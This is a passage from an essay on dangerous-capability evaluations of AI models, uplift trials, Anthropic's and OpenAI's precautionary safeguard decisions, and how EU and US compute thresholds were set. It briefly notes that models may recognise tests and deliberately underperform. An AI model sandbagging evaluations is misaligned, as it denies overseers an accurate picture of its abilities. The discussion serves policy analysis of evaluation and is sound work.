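| Task | Written questions about biology | Complete laboratory work by novices |
| Pass mark | Low | High |
| Effort to draw out the model's ability | Months of extra training and custom tools | The model as ordinary customers use it |
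| Statistical test | Weak evidence of uplift is enough | Only strong evidence counts |
| Human comparison | An expert with an hour and no tools | An expert with a week and full access to tools |

How hard evaluators try to draw out a model's ability can completely change a test's result. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of a set of software flaws. Researchers on another project then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them after several. If the red line were set at 50 percent, only the second test would have shown that the model had crossed it. Evaluators who want to avoid missing a dangerous capability should try at least as hard as an attacker would, but that takes time and money, and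 they have to guess how hard a well-funded attacker would try.

Comparisons with experts are just as sensitive to the set-up. When the organisation FutureHouse tested troubleshooting of laboratory procedures, AI models did much worse than researchers with doctorates, but the researchers could use tools such as web search and the models couldn't. A company could cite this as evidence of safety, though the result might have been different if the models had been able to look things up.

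Developers also have to decide how early to act. They commonly set a safety buffer, so that tests trigger a response before a model reaches the red line. The buffer may be measured in months or in additional training, and is meant to give the company time to prepare safeguards. A longer buffer produces more false alarms. Barnett and Thiergart of MIRI doubt that any buffer is reliable, because a dangerous ability could appear at the same time as the milder one that was supposed to warn of it. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and do badly on purpose.

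### A trial with human participants

A human uplift trial tests more directly whether an AI model helps people, by comparing those who have one with those who don't. One that OpenAI published in January 2024 recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the other half could also use GPT-4. All the participants answered written questions about the stages of making and releasing a biological weapon, and experts marked the answers out of ten.

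GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the students. Neither increase was statistically significant, meaning differences this large could easily arise by chance.

OpenAI treated a score of at least eight out of ten as a sign of increased concern. According to *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (Righetti, 2024), the researchers acknowledged that they had chosen this number fairly arbitrarily and that much depended on who did the marking. A threshold of seven would have been about as easy to defend and would have made the company worry sooner.

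The trial was too small to show that GPT-4 gave no useful help. To see why, suppose that 5 percent of novices can complete some laboratory task with the internet alone and 15 percent can with a model. This would be a threefold increase, but a trial with 25 people in each group would have at best about one chance in five of detecting it. To have an 80 percent chance at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers would need about this many people in each group:

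(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ (0.15 − 0.05)² ≈ 137

The 1.96 comes from the significance level. At 5 percent, the researchers accept a false alarm in one out of twenty trials of a model that makes no difference. If they accepted one in five instead, 1.96 would become 1.28 and they would need only about 79 people in each group. Rudner quoted a statistics textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the customary levels. A regulator who worries more about missing a real effect than about false alarms has good reason to choose a higher level, especially when each participant is expensive.

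Luca Righetti, who writes about AI risk, proposes a very expensive trial as a gold standard. Non-experts would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half of them with an AI mentor and half with only the internet. Each would get $50,000, three months and a secure laboratory set up like a garage lab. They would have to find the right procedure, buy the equipment and learn the manual skills themselves. The participants' budgets alone would come to $13.7 million with 137 people in each group, or $7.9 million with 79.

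Even this trial would require a value judgment. Righetti asks whether a success rate of 5 percent would be frightening enough to justify drastic action, or whether it would take 50 percent. One reader asked what to conclude if both groups did well. Another answered that this would be bad news, but that restricting the model would do little good because people could succeed without it.

The size of a trial can determine what counts as a red line. Raman and colleagues recommend that developers look for any "substantial" increase in risk, which they define as greater than detectable. In the example above, an increase from 5 to 15 percent would probably be detected with 137 people in each group but not with 25. If the definition is read literally, a company could keep the same increase from counting as substantial by running a smaller trial.

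### Proving danger or ruling it out

Righetti wants harder tests because a model that fails the existing ones is probably safe, but people can still doubt that a model that passes them is dangerous. The UK's AI Safety Institute found that leading models answered difficult biology questions as well as doctoral students who had an hour for each question and could look things up. Sceptics could reply that knowing facts is not the same as adapting a procedure to a particular laboratory. If a model could do that too, they could say that a beginner wouldn't know what to ask it or how to handle a pipette. Companies then write a harder test, and sceptics can dispute that one too.

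Righetti fears that models could match experts on every available test while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify measures such as locking down a model or pausing development. He therefore wants people to agree in advance on tests that would justify them. His reasons are partly political. Such measures place large burdens on the company and on everyone who would have benefited, so they are all owed convincing evidence.

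Some of Righetti's readers thought he was asking for too much. One, who had learned to use a pipette as a school pupil, called the lack of such skills "a very thin line of defense". Many people have spent a month in a laboratory, and an attacker needs only one of them to help.

Barnett and Thiergart disagree with the other half of Righetti's claim, that a model which fails is probably safe. A model that passes a test can do at least what the test required, but a model may fail only because the evaluators didn't find the right way to ask. The jump from 5 to 71 percent in the software test supports their view. Righetti's claim is more plausible when the test is easy and evaluators have made a serious effort than when the test is hard and they ran it quickly before a release.

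*International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a proposal by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil that would put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to provide evidence that a model is safe. Ideally, developers would prove that they understand how the model reaches its conclusions. Miotti and Wasil concede that nobody can do this yet, so in practice a developer might have to show through a broader risk assessment that the danger stays below a set level. This assessment could be a safety case, a structured argument in which the developer identifies the hazards and defends its precautions with evidence.

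When the evidence is thin, a company that requires proof of danger before acting releases the model, while one that has to rule out danger adds safeguards or delays release. Similarly, a provider above the EU's compute threshold stays in the systemic-risk class unless it can show that its model doesn't belong there. Under the rule derived earlier, someone who requires a 95 percent probability of danger before acting treats a false alarm as 19 times as bad as a miss, because F ÷ (F + M) equals 0.95 when F is 19 times M. Someone who requires 99 percent confidence that the model is safe treats a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

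Few people who ask for proof would say that a needless safeguard is 19 times as bad as helping a terrorist make a weapon. They may be thinking of a much more burdensome response, such as a long pause, or they may expect the evidence to improve soon. But if the response is a small burden and the possible harm is a pandemic, a demand for near-certainty is hard to defend.

### Anthropic's decision in May 2025

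Anthropic faced this choice when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Its policy at the time grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Earlier models had needed only ASL-2. The next level, ASL-3, was for models that could substantially help people with a basic technical background obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this. In trials of how well people could plan to acquire biological weapons, the model gave a "clear uplift", according to the newsletter *AISN 56*, but turning a good plan into a working weapon takes much more work. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Safeguards at Anthropic*, the company's Jared Kaplan said, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". The company couldn't rule out that the model would help a novice terrorist make a far more destructive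 weapon than they could make otherwise, so it wanted to "bias towards caution".

Anthropic therefore released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, which it had never used for a model before. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes one set of measures to make the model harder to misuse for catastrophic harm and another to prevent theft of its parameters. The company had begun preparing them early because it expected a model to come close to the line soon. The security measures were aimed at sophisticated attackers other than governments. According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, they included limits on data leaving the company's network, which could help staff notice and stop someone copying the parameters.

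The decision applied only to Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 protections* (2025) reports that the company released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day without ASL-3 safeguards, after concluding from its tests that the model didn't need them. Anthropic could also return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further tests showed that it was less dangerous than feared.

Anthropic acted on a probability well short of proof, which makes sense under the earlier rule if a miss is much worse than a false alarm. It didn't publish a probability below which the danger would count as ruled out. Two employees could therefore have applied the same policy to the same results and reached different verdicts, if one took "rule out" to mean a probability below 5 percent and the other took it to mean below 0.1 percent.

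OpenAI had earlier been more willing to conclude that a model was below the line. In 2024 it said that its model o1-preview could not meaningfully help novices make chemical or biological weapons. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence argued that the company's test results didn't clearly establish this. In July 2025, two months after Anthropic's decision, OpenAI also took a precautionary approach. It treated ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, as having reached the High level in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

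The possibility of danger was enough to justify safeguards on ChatGPT agent, a released product. OpenAI took more disruptive steps in response to Astra in September 2026, including interrupting some training, but it also had more direct evidence of what that model could do.

Once a company can no longer rule out a dangerous ability, it has to show that its safeguards work. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, the researcher Buck Shlegeris predicted that companies would soon be unable to argue that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities. But tests of safeguards involve inductive risk too. A filter that lets through 1 percent of attacks would still have about a 5 percent chance of blocking all 300 attempts in a test. Whether 300 failed attempts are enough evidence that the filter works depends on how many attempts real attackers will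 make and how much harm one success could do.

### Reporting uncertainty instead of a verdict

Anthropic's statement that it could not rule out the risk was much better supported than "Opus 4 is dangerous" or "Opus 4 is safe" would have been. The philosopher Gregor Betz's *In defence of the value free ideal* (2013) argues that scientific advisers can always fall back on such statements. If they don't know whether a claim is true, they can give a range, say what would follow from each assumption, or admit that they don't know. A sufficiently cautious statement can be as certain as the fact that plutonium is toxic, so nobody has to weigh the consequences of its being wrong.

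Betz's defence improves on Jeffrey's because it doesn't require scientists to give a probability. His example is the guidance of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research. The guidance distinguishes six levels of knowledge, from a process that scientists barely understand to a quantity for which they can give a full probability distribution, and recommends a suitable kind of statement for each. Evaluators of an AI model could do the same. Instead of a 5 percent chance, they might report a chance between 1 and 20 percent, or only that they failed to make the model complete the task in 200 hours of trying.

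Betz also wants this kind of advice for a democratic reason. If experts build their own values into their findings, a few unelected people end up choosing a society's goals. That worry is stronger for a company's staff, who answer to an employer that wants to sell the model.

Douglas had objected to an earlier version of this defence, arguing that a statement of uncertainty can itself be wrong, so scientists must still judge whether it is accurate enough. Betz answers that scientists can keep weakening the statement until any remaining doubt about it is too small to matter. This seems right, but weaker statements are less useful. Scientists could truthfully say "we cannot rule out that this model is dangerous" whether the chance of danger is 5 percent or 0.01 percent, yet a company might reasonably treat the two cases very differently.

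Other philosophers doubt that advisers can keep to such statements in practice. One response to Betz, *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, argues that even the climate panel has to "translate" claims. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that advisers can't avoid making value judgments, for practical reasons. An evaluator faces this difficulty when a safety policy has only two categories, High and not High, and must choose one even when they believe there is a 5 percent chance that a model is High. Dressel's *Inductive risk* argues that the argument from inductive risk is a powerful criticism of value-free science but does not completely refute it.

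Betz's advice is most useful to a developer as a way to separate reporting the evidence from deciding on release. Evaluators can publish the range, the effort they made, the borderline results and how the verdict would change under other pass marks. Whoever decides on release can then explain which mistakes they were more willing to risk. Outsiders could accept the evidence and still challenge the decision, which they can't do if the company publishes only a verdict.

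The evaluators' report would still have involved value judgments, because they would have had to choose which tasks to test and when to stop testing. But readers could at least have seen many of those judgments, unlike the ones the pathologists made about borderline slides.

### What precaution costs

Acting before the evidence is conclusive means applying safeguards to some models that are harmless. The company pays for security and monitoring, and its customers get a less useful model. Much of that loss could fall on scientists, because limits on questions about how a virus spreads affect vaccine researchers as well as the terrorist who very occasionally asks.

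Suppose people send a model a million harmless biology questions a month and ten malicious ones. A strict filter blocks 95 percent of the malicious questions and 1 percent of the harmless ones. A looser filter blocks 80 percent and 0.1 percent.

| | Strict filter | Looser filter |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious questions blocked | 9.5 | 8 |
| Harmless questions blocked | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The strict filter blocks 9,000 more harmless questions a month to stop an average of 1.5 more malicious ones. This does little harm if most of the 9,000 come from students who can find the answer in a textbook, but it could lead to deaths if some come from a team working on a vaccine during an epidemic. Researchers could measure how often each of these happens, but the company would still have to decide how many delayed experiments it would accept to stop one more malicious request.

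Stronger safeguards adopted as a precaution could also become permanent without anyone learning whether the model was dangerous. A company that has already paid for them may see little reason to spend $13.7 million on a trial to find out whether it needed them. Setting a date to review the decision would help, as would public funding for the trial.

Cheaper safeguards would reduce the disagreement between the two directors. If the company gave vetted researchers a version of the model without the biology filters, fewer legitimate projects would suffer and the cost of a false alarm might fall from €10 million to €1 million. If the cost of a miss stayed at €40 million, Director B's bar would drop from 20 percent to about 2.4 percent. Both directors would then vote for the safeguards at a probability of 5 percent.

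## Who had a say in the thresholds

A director who votes for weaker safeguards accepts a risk mostly on behalf of strangers, since few victims of an attack would work for the company. Officials and legislators also accept risk mostly on behalf of strangers when they set a compute threshold. The decision procedure determines whether those strangers can object beforehand.

| Procedure | Who could take part | When | Main question | What changed |
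|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | Officials and the outsiders they consulted | Before the president signed it | Which models developers must report | No public draft to compare |
| US Commerce Department proposal, 2024 | Anyone, in writing | More than ten months after 10^26 took effect | How developers should report | The president revoked the order four months later |
| EU AI Act, final negotiations, 2023 | Parliament, national governments and the Commission, while companies lobbied them | Before the law passed | Whether to regulate general-purpose models, and which ones | A compromise with a threshold of 10^25 |
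| American state laws, 2024 to 2026 | Legislators, with letters and testimony from outsiders | Before the laws passed | Which developers and harms to cover | New conditions on cost or revenue, but still 10^26 |
| EU Code of Practice, 2024 to 2025 | Nearly 1,000 participants, with extra workshops for model developers | After the Act fixed 10^25 | How developers can comply | Several duties became weaker between drafts |
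| EU guidelines, 2025 | Any interested party, in writing | After the Act fixed 10^25 | Which models count as general-purpose | 10^22 became 10^23 |

The EU's most open procedures began when 10^25 was already law. They could influence the rules around that figure but not the figure itself.

### American orders and statutes

President Biden issued the 2023 executive order partly under the Defense Production Act, so he didn't need a new vote in Congress to make companies report. The White House also chose whom to consult. RAND staff contributed to the drafting, but most companies, researchers and campaigners had no formal chance to comment on the 10^26 threshold before it took effect.

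In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a detailed reporting rule and invited public comments. Critics could now dispute specifics, such as the official estimate of how many hours the reports would take. But President Trump revoked the executive order behind the rule in January 2025, so the comments had little time to influence it.

The state legislatures worked more openly. Anyone could read the bills before the votes, and companies and campaign groups wrote letters for and against them. Legislators added a training-cost condition to SB 1047, switched to a revenue condition in New York and lowered the number of victims in California's definition of catastrophic risk, but they kept the 10^26 threshold each time. Perhaps they saw little to gain from debating a technical figure that the federal government had already used.

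California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider input from groups such as academics, industry and open-source developers. It can only recommend changes, so raising or lowering the threshold of 10^26 operations would still take a new law.

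### Private talks on the AI Act

EU laws are usually settled in a trilogue, a series of closed meetings between negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission. Outsiders can still lobby the negotiators. In October 2023, for example, Google (2023) warned against "hasty and substantive changes" to the AI Act and asked the negotiators to regulate general-purpose AI only in high-risk uses. Such a law would have had little need for a compute threshold.

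Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) accused policymakers of giving large technology companies privileged access during these talks. The group campaigns against corporate lobbying. Its account is a good reason to ask who met whom, but it doesn't establish that any company influenced the choice of 10^25. Google didn't get its main request, since the Act regulates the models themselves.

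Scientists also had a role, though the timing limited it. The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) had advised on the Act since 2020. But according to the editors' note in the study by Erben and colleagues, it began examining which technical parts of the rules for general-purpose models needed clarification only after the December 2023 agreement, when negotiators had already settled on 10^25. The JRC's internal study, which included two outside experts, concluded that more scientific work was necessary.

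One argument for closed talks is that negotiators can offer concessions they would struggle to make in public. Without some concessions, the Act might have had no rules for these models at all. Parliament and the Council then had to approve the whole text, but a member who disliked only the compute figure had little chance of changing it at that stage.

### How 10^22 became 10^23

The Commission's 2025 guidelines deal with a lower threshold, which separates general-purpose AI models from other models. Providers of models above it must meet the AI Act's basic duties on documentation, copyright and training data. The Act suggests that a model is general-purpose if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on "a large amount of data", but it doesn't specify how much.

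The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* proposed to settle this with a compute figure. Any model that could generate text or images, and had used more than 10^22 operations in training, would presumably be general-purpose. For a model with exactly a billion parameters, the usual formula shows how much data that implies, and how much the final figure of 10^23 implies:

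10^22 ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 trillion tokens

10^23 ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 17 trillion tokens

The consultation ran from 22 April to 22 May 2025. Hundreds of stakeholders contributed, according to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Four responses from organisations with different interests illustrate some of the range of views.

Banks mainly wanted to avoid becoming model providers by accident. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe's *Consultation Response* (2025) asked the Commission to treat fine-tuning as an ordinary business activity. It accepted the 10^22 threshold as reasonable for now, but said compute was not the best measure of generality and suggested also looking at the range of tasks a model can do and the kinds of input it accepts. It also complained that developers often keep their compute figures secret,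 so a bank may be unable to tell whether it counts as a provider.

The *Statement of the Consultation for the Commission Guidelines* (2025) from FIZ Karlsruhe, a German non-profit research institute, rejected the 10^22 threshold and the use of compute as the sole test. It offered three alternatives. Providers could assess the risks of a model's possible uses, or the Commission could rely on several benchmarks. If compute was unavoidable, the Commission could set a low threshold below which no model counts and a high one above which every model does, then judge the models in between individually. The institute thought companies would have little reason to score low on benchmarks deliberately, because a low score makes a product look bad.

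One of the institute's examples is unconvincing. It cited a claim that OpenAI's o4-mini has about 8 billion parameters, and worried that such a capable model might fall below a threshold of 10^22 FLOP. A model of that size reaches 10^22 FLOP after about 210 billion training tokens, and the Commission's examples include a much smaller model trained on 36 trillion tokens.

BSA (2025), a trade association for business software companies, called the threshold "arbitrary" and wanted a test based on a model's core capabilities instead. It argued that a company that adapts a model to filter emails shouldn't have the same duties as one that builds a broad public chatbot.

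Microsoft's German subsidiary asked for a threshold of 10^26 floating-point operations instead of 10^25, according to *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register. In *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, Microsoft supports using compute for now because, though imperfect, it is a better measure than the amount of data or money spent on a model. In the long run, Microsoft prefers direct tests of capability.

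Microsoft Germany sent this paper to the German economy ministry on 23 June, a month after the consultation closed. A week later, the Commission showed an earlier version of the guidelines to national governments. Nothing in the register indicates that the ministry passed the arguments on. Still, a company with lobbyists in a national capital can also try to reach the Commission through that country's government, a route that a university group training a small model is less likely to have.

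The final guidelines appeared on 18 July.

| Point | April draft | July guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Compute figure | 10^22 | 10^23 |
| What the model can generate | Text or images | Text, speech, images from text or video from text |
| Effect of passing the figure | A rebuttable presumption | An "indicative criterion", one sign among others |
| When a modifier takes on the basic duties | About 3 × 10^21 operations | A third of the original model's training compute |
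| Accepted error in a compute estimate | 5% | 30% |

The new rule for modifiers mattered a great deal to firms like AFME's members. For example, the legal publisher that fine-tuned Llama 3.1 405B used 2.4 × 10^22 operations, about seven times the draft's threshold, so the draft would presumably have made it a provider. That amount of compute is about 1/500 of the threshold in the final text.

The European Commission explained the move to 10^23 in a footnote. Its original list of models with about a billion parameters included several that took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. Academic groups and non-profits had trained those models purely for research, so the Commission decided they were "unrepresentative of models that should be in scope". Of the eight widely used models on the new list, six took more than 10^23 operations, one took about 10^23 and one took 7.5 × 10^22.

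An engineer could check the compute estimates on the list, but which models belong on it depends on whom the law is for. Leaving out university models is defensible because the duties would take up a larger share of a small research group's time. But the higher threshold also helps companies. A business that trains a billion-parameter model on 5 trillion tokens uses 3 × 10^22 operations and now falls below the threshold, so authors will probably get no summary of what it trained on. The Commission could instead have kept 10^22 and exempted non-commercial research.

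It is unclear whether the comments caused the change. The Commission says only that it took them into account, along with advice from outside experts. None of the four organisations asked for 10^23, though one of the hundreds of others may have. The Commission didn't adopt a capability test, but it said it might use benchmarks later.

Microsoft had also asked the Commission not to count the computation used to generate synthetic data, and it got part of what it wanted. Developers can leave out the computation for synthetic data that anyone can access, but they must count it for private synthetic data, including samples they threw away. They don't have to count the computation used to train a larger model that a smaller one imitates, or to run failed experiments that only taught the staff something.

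If the synthetic text was private, those rules put the invented model with 60 billion active parameters at about 1.06 × 10^25 operations, just above the EU's threshold. But the accepted error is 30 percent, so its developer could honestly estimate 9 × 10^24 and not notify anyone. For a model near the threshold, an error allowance in an annex can therefore matter as much as the threshold itself.

### Drafting the Code of Practice

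Far more people took part in drafting the Code of Practice. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes an open call in July 2024 and an opening meeting that September with nearly 1,000 participants. Independent experts chaired four working groups and wrote the drafts. Participants could comment in meetings or in writing within two weeks. Model developers also had their own workshops with the chairs, because the Code was mainly for them.

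*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the campaign group LobbyControl based on lobby papers and interviews with insiders, describes how differently the meetings worked for everyone else. Participants had to submit questions in advance and vote for the ones they liked, and the AI Office would normally consider the top ten. They couldn't unmute themselves or write in a chat, so they reacted to speakers with emojis. The secretary general of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of participants but never received one, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen to find possible allies.

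Insiders also said that the AI Office didn't circulate minutes of the developers' workshops, despite a commitment to do so. Civil-society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. One participant recalled hearing that only minor changes were still possible.

Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Other stakeholders did outnumber developers, but an hour in a small workshop with the people writing the text probably gives a participant more influence than many hours on mute, so the campaigners have the better argument.

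Between the second and third drafts, the drafters moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the mandatory risks to the optional ones. Google and Microsoft had both asked for this, in identical words. The drafters also changed a duty to check the copyright status of outside datasets into a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to get information. The timing suggests that company requests may have had an influence, but the drafters gave their own reasons for narrowing the list of risks and may have reached the same view independently.

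Pressure also came from outside the working groups. Euronews (2025) reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission objecting to the Code. In June, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the drafting neared its end.

The consultants who supported the process drew complaints as well. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the two campaign groups planned to take the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. One of the firms, Wavestone, had helped Microsoft promote its AI assistant to French companies. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, said that such ties aren't automatically a conflict of interest. Insiders described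 the consultants' work as organising meetings and summarising comments. Even so, summarising hundreds of comments gives a consultant some influence over which ones the drafters notice.

There is a reasonable case for giving developers extra time with the chairs. They know which tests are feasible, and the AI Act didn't require the AI Office to include civil society at all. The Code is also voluntary, so it achieves little if developers refuse to sign it. The need for their signatures also gives them bargaining power that no other participant has. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says that negotiators introduced general-purpose AI late in the legislative process and left its rules fairly vague. The Code's drafters therefore had more to decide.

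### Who can change 10^25

The Commission can replace the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act. Under Article 97 of the AI Act, it must first consult experts from every member state. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. An objection needs a majority of all members in Parliament or a qualified majority of governments in the Council. Either can also take this power away from the Commission.

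But they can't amend the act. If the Commission proposed 10^26 and most members of Parliament preferred 3 × 10^25, they would have to choose between 10^26 and the existing threshold. Whoever writes the proposal therefore has a strong influence on the result, even though elected politicians can block it.

Scientists have only an advisory role. The scientific panel can raise alerts about individual models, but it can't change the threshold. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the Commission planned to rely on these alerts until it gained its full powers in August 2026. The panel seems to have first met only shortly before that date, so it can't have filled much of the enforcement gap.

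The JRC also managed a pool of 15 outside experts between September 2024 and June 2025. They advised on how to classify models, commented on the guidelines and produced the six studies, including the one by Erben and colleagues. Few AI companies publish how they train their models, so even experts with no stake in the outcome can depend on the industry for their facts. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that much of their guidance comes from scarce data and informal conversations with AI company employees.

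### What to ask the public

Respondents to a consultation choose themselves and usually have something at stake, so it isn't a survey of public opinion. The AI Office's main questions about the threshold were also poorly suited to finding out how much risk people accept. It told respondents that a pragmatic metric was "highly desirable", then asked whether they agreed that compute was currently the best one and whether 10^22 was reasonable. Most people who might die in an epidemic couldn't answer that last question, though a bank's lawyers could, and an answer wouldn't show how much risk the respondent would accept.

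Suppose a polling company asks a random sample, "Should the government check AI models trained with more than 10^25 operations?" If 70 percent say yes, they may just like the idea of checks. They might also have said yes to 10^24 or 10^26, so the result is little help in deciding where the line should be.

A better question would describe both the risk and the benefit. For example, a survey could ask whether a company should be allowed to release a model that might help scientists find new medicines but add a one in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. Other respondents could see a chance of one in 100,000, or a different benefit. Experts could then turn the accepted risk into a capability threshold, using the method that Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung suggest for a risk limit set by a regulator.

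The wording would still affect the answers. Some people who reject a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of 1,000 deaths might accept an average of 0.1 deaths a year, which is the same expected loss. Their answers alone wouldn't show whether they had miscalculated or particularly wanted to avoid large disasters.

In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose people by lot, and the members hear from experts and discuss the question before they vote. An assembly is usually smaller than a survey sample, so its margin of error is larger. A random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of about 3 percentage points, while a group of 150 has one of about 8. Organisers also choose which experts speak, and could steer the result by inviting only developers or only campaigners.

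### Should more people have a say?

Supporters of wider participation argue that people exposed to a danger should help decide how much risk is acceptable, just as residents expect a say before someone builds a chemical plant nearby. They say engineers have no special authority to set that level, because it is a value judgment.

Citizens can discuss which harms matter most and how much delay is worth accepting to avoid them, even if few can judge whether discarded synthetic data belongs in a compute count. Technical difficulty is therefore only a limited objection to involving the public in setting thresholds. The objection is stronger when nobody can estimate the risk, because an assembly would then be voting on invented probabilities.

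A more serious problem is that a citizens' assembly may be too slow. The Commission consulted on its guidelines and published them in less than three months, finishing only two weeks before the duties began. An assembly could easily have taken longer. It might work better for setting a value that changes slowly, such as the accepted yearly risk of a mass-casualty attack, while officials update the compute figure that follows from it.

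Opening a procedure to everyone doesn't give everyone equal influence. One source told Corporate Europe Observatory that large technology companies had more policy staff than all the civil-society organisations combined. An extra round of comments takes a company's policy team a few more hours, but it may keep a charity's only AI specialist from doing anything else. Choosing participants at random avoids this problem. Paying small organisations to take part, or publishing the minutes of private workshops, would reduce it.

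The strongest reply to all of this is that elected politicians have already chosen the thresholds. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois voted for 10^26, and the European Parliament voted for an Act that contains 10^25. Voters can remove these politicians. A few hundred self-selected commenters, or 150 people chosen by lot, have no comparable mandate, and it would be odd to let them overrule a parliament.

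That reply is persuasive for the state laws, but less so for decisions that legislators left to others, such as the move to 10^23 or the contents of the Code. Those decisions can even conflict with the law. On 19 February 2026 the European Ombudswoman opened an inquiry after a member of the European Parliament complained about possible discrepancies between the Act and the Code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026). Elected legislators approved the Act's requirement that providers keep information on the energy used to develop their models, but the voluntary Code allegedly exempts providers from it in some circumstances.

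Elections also give no say to people outside the jurisdiction. A pathogen made with help from a Californian model could kill people in Kenya, who can't vote in California or the EU. More hearings in California wouldn't give them much say either, unless the state sought views from abroad.
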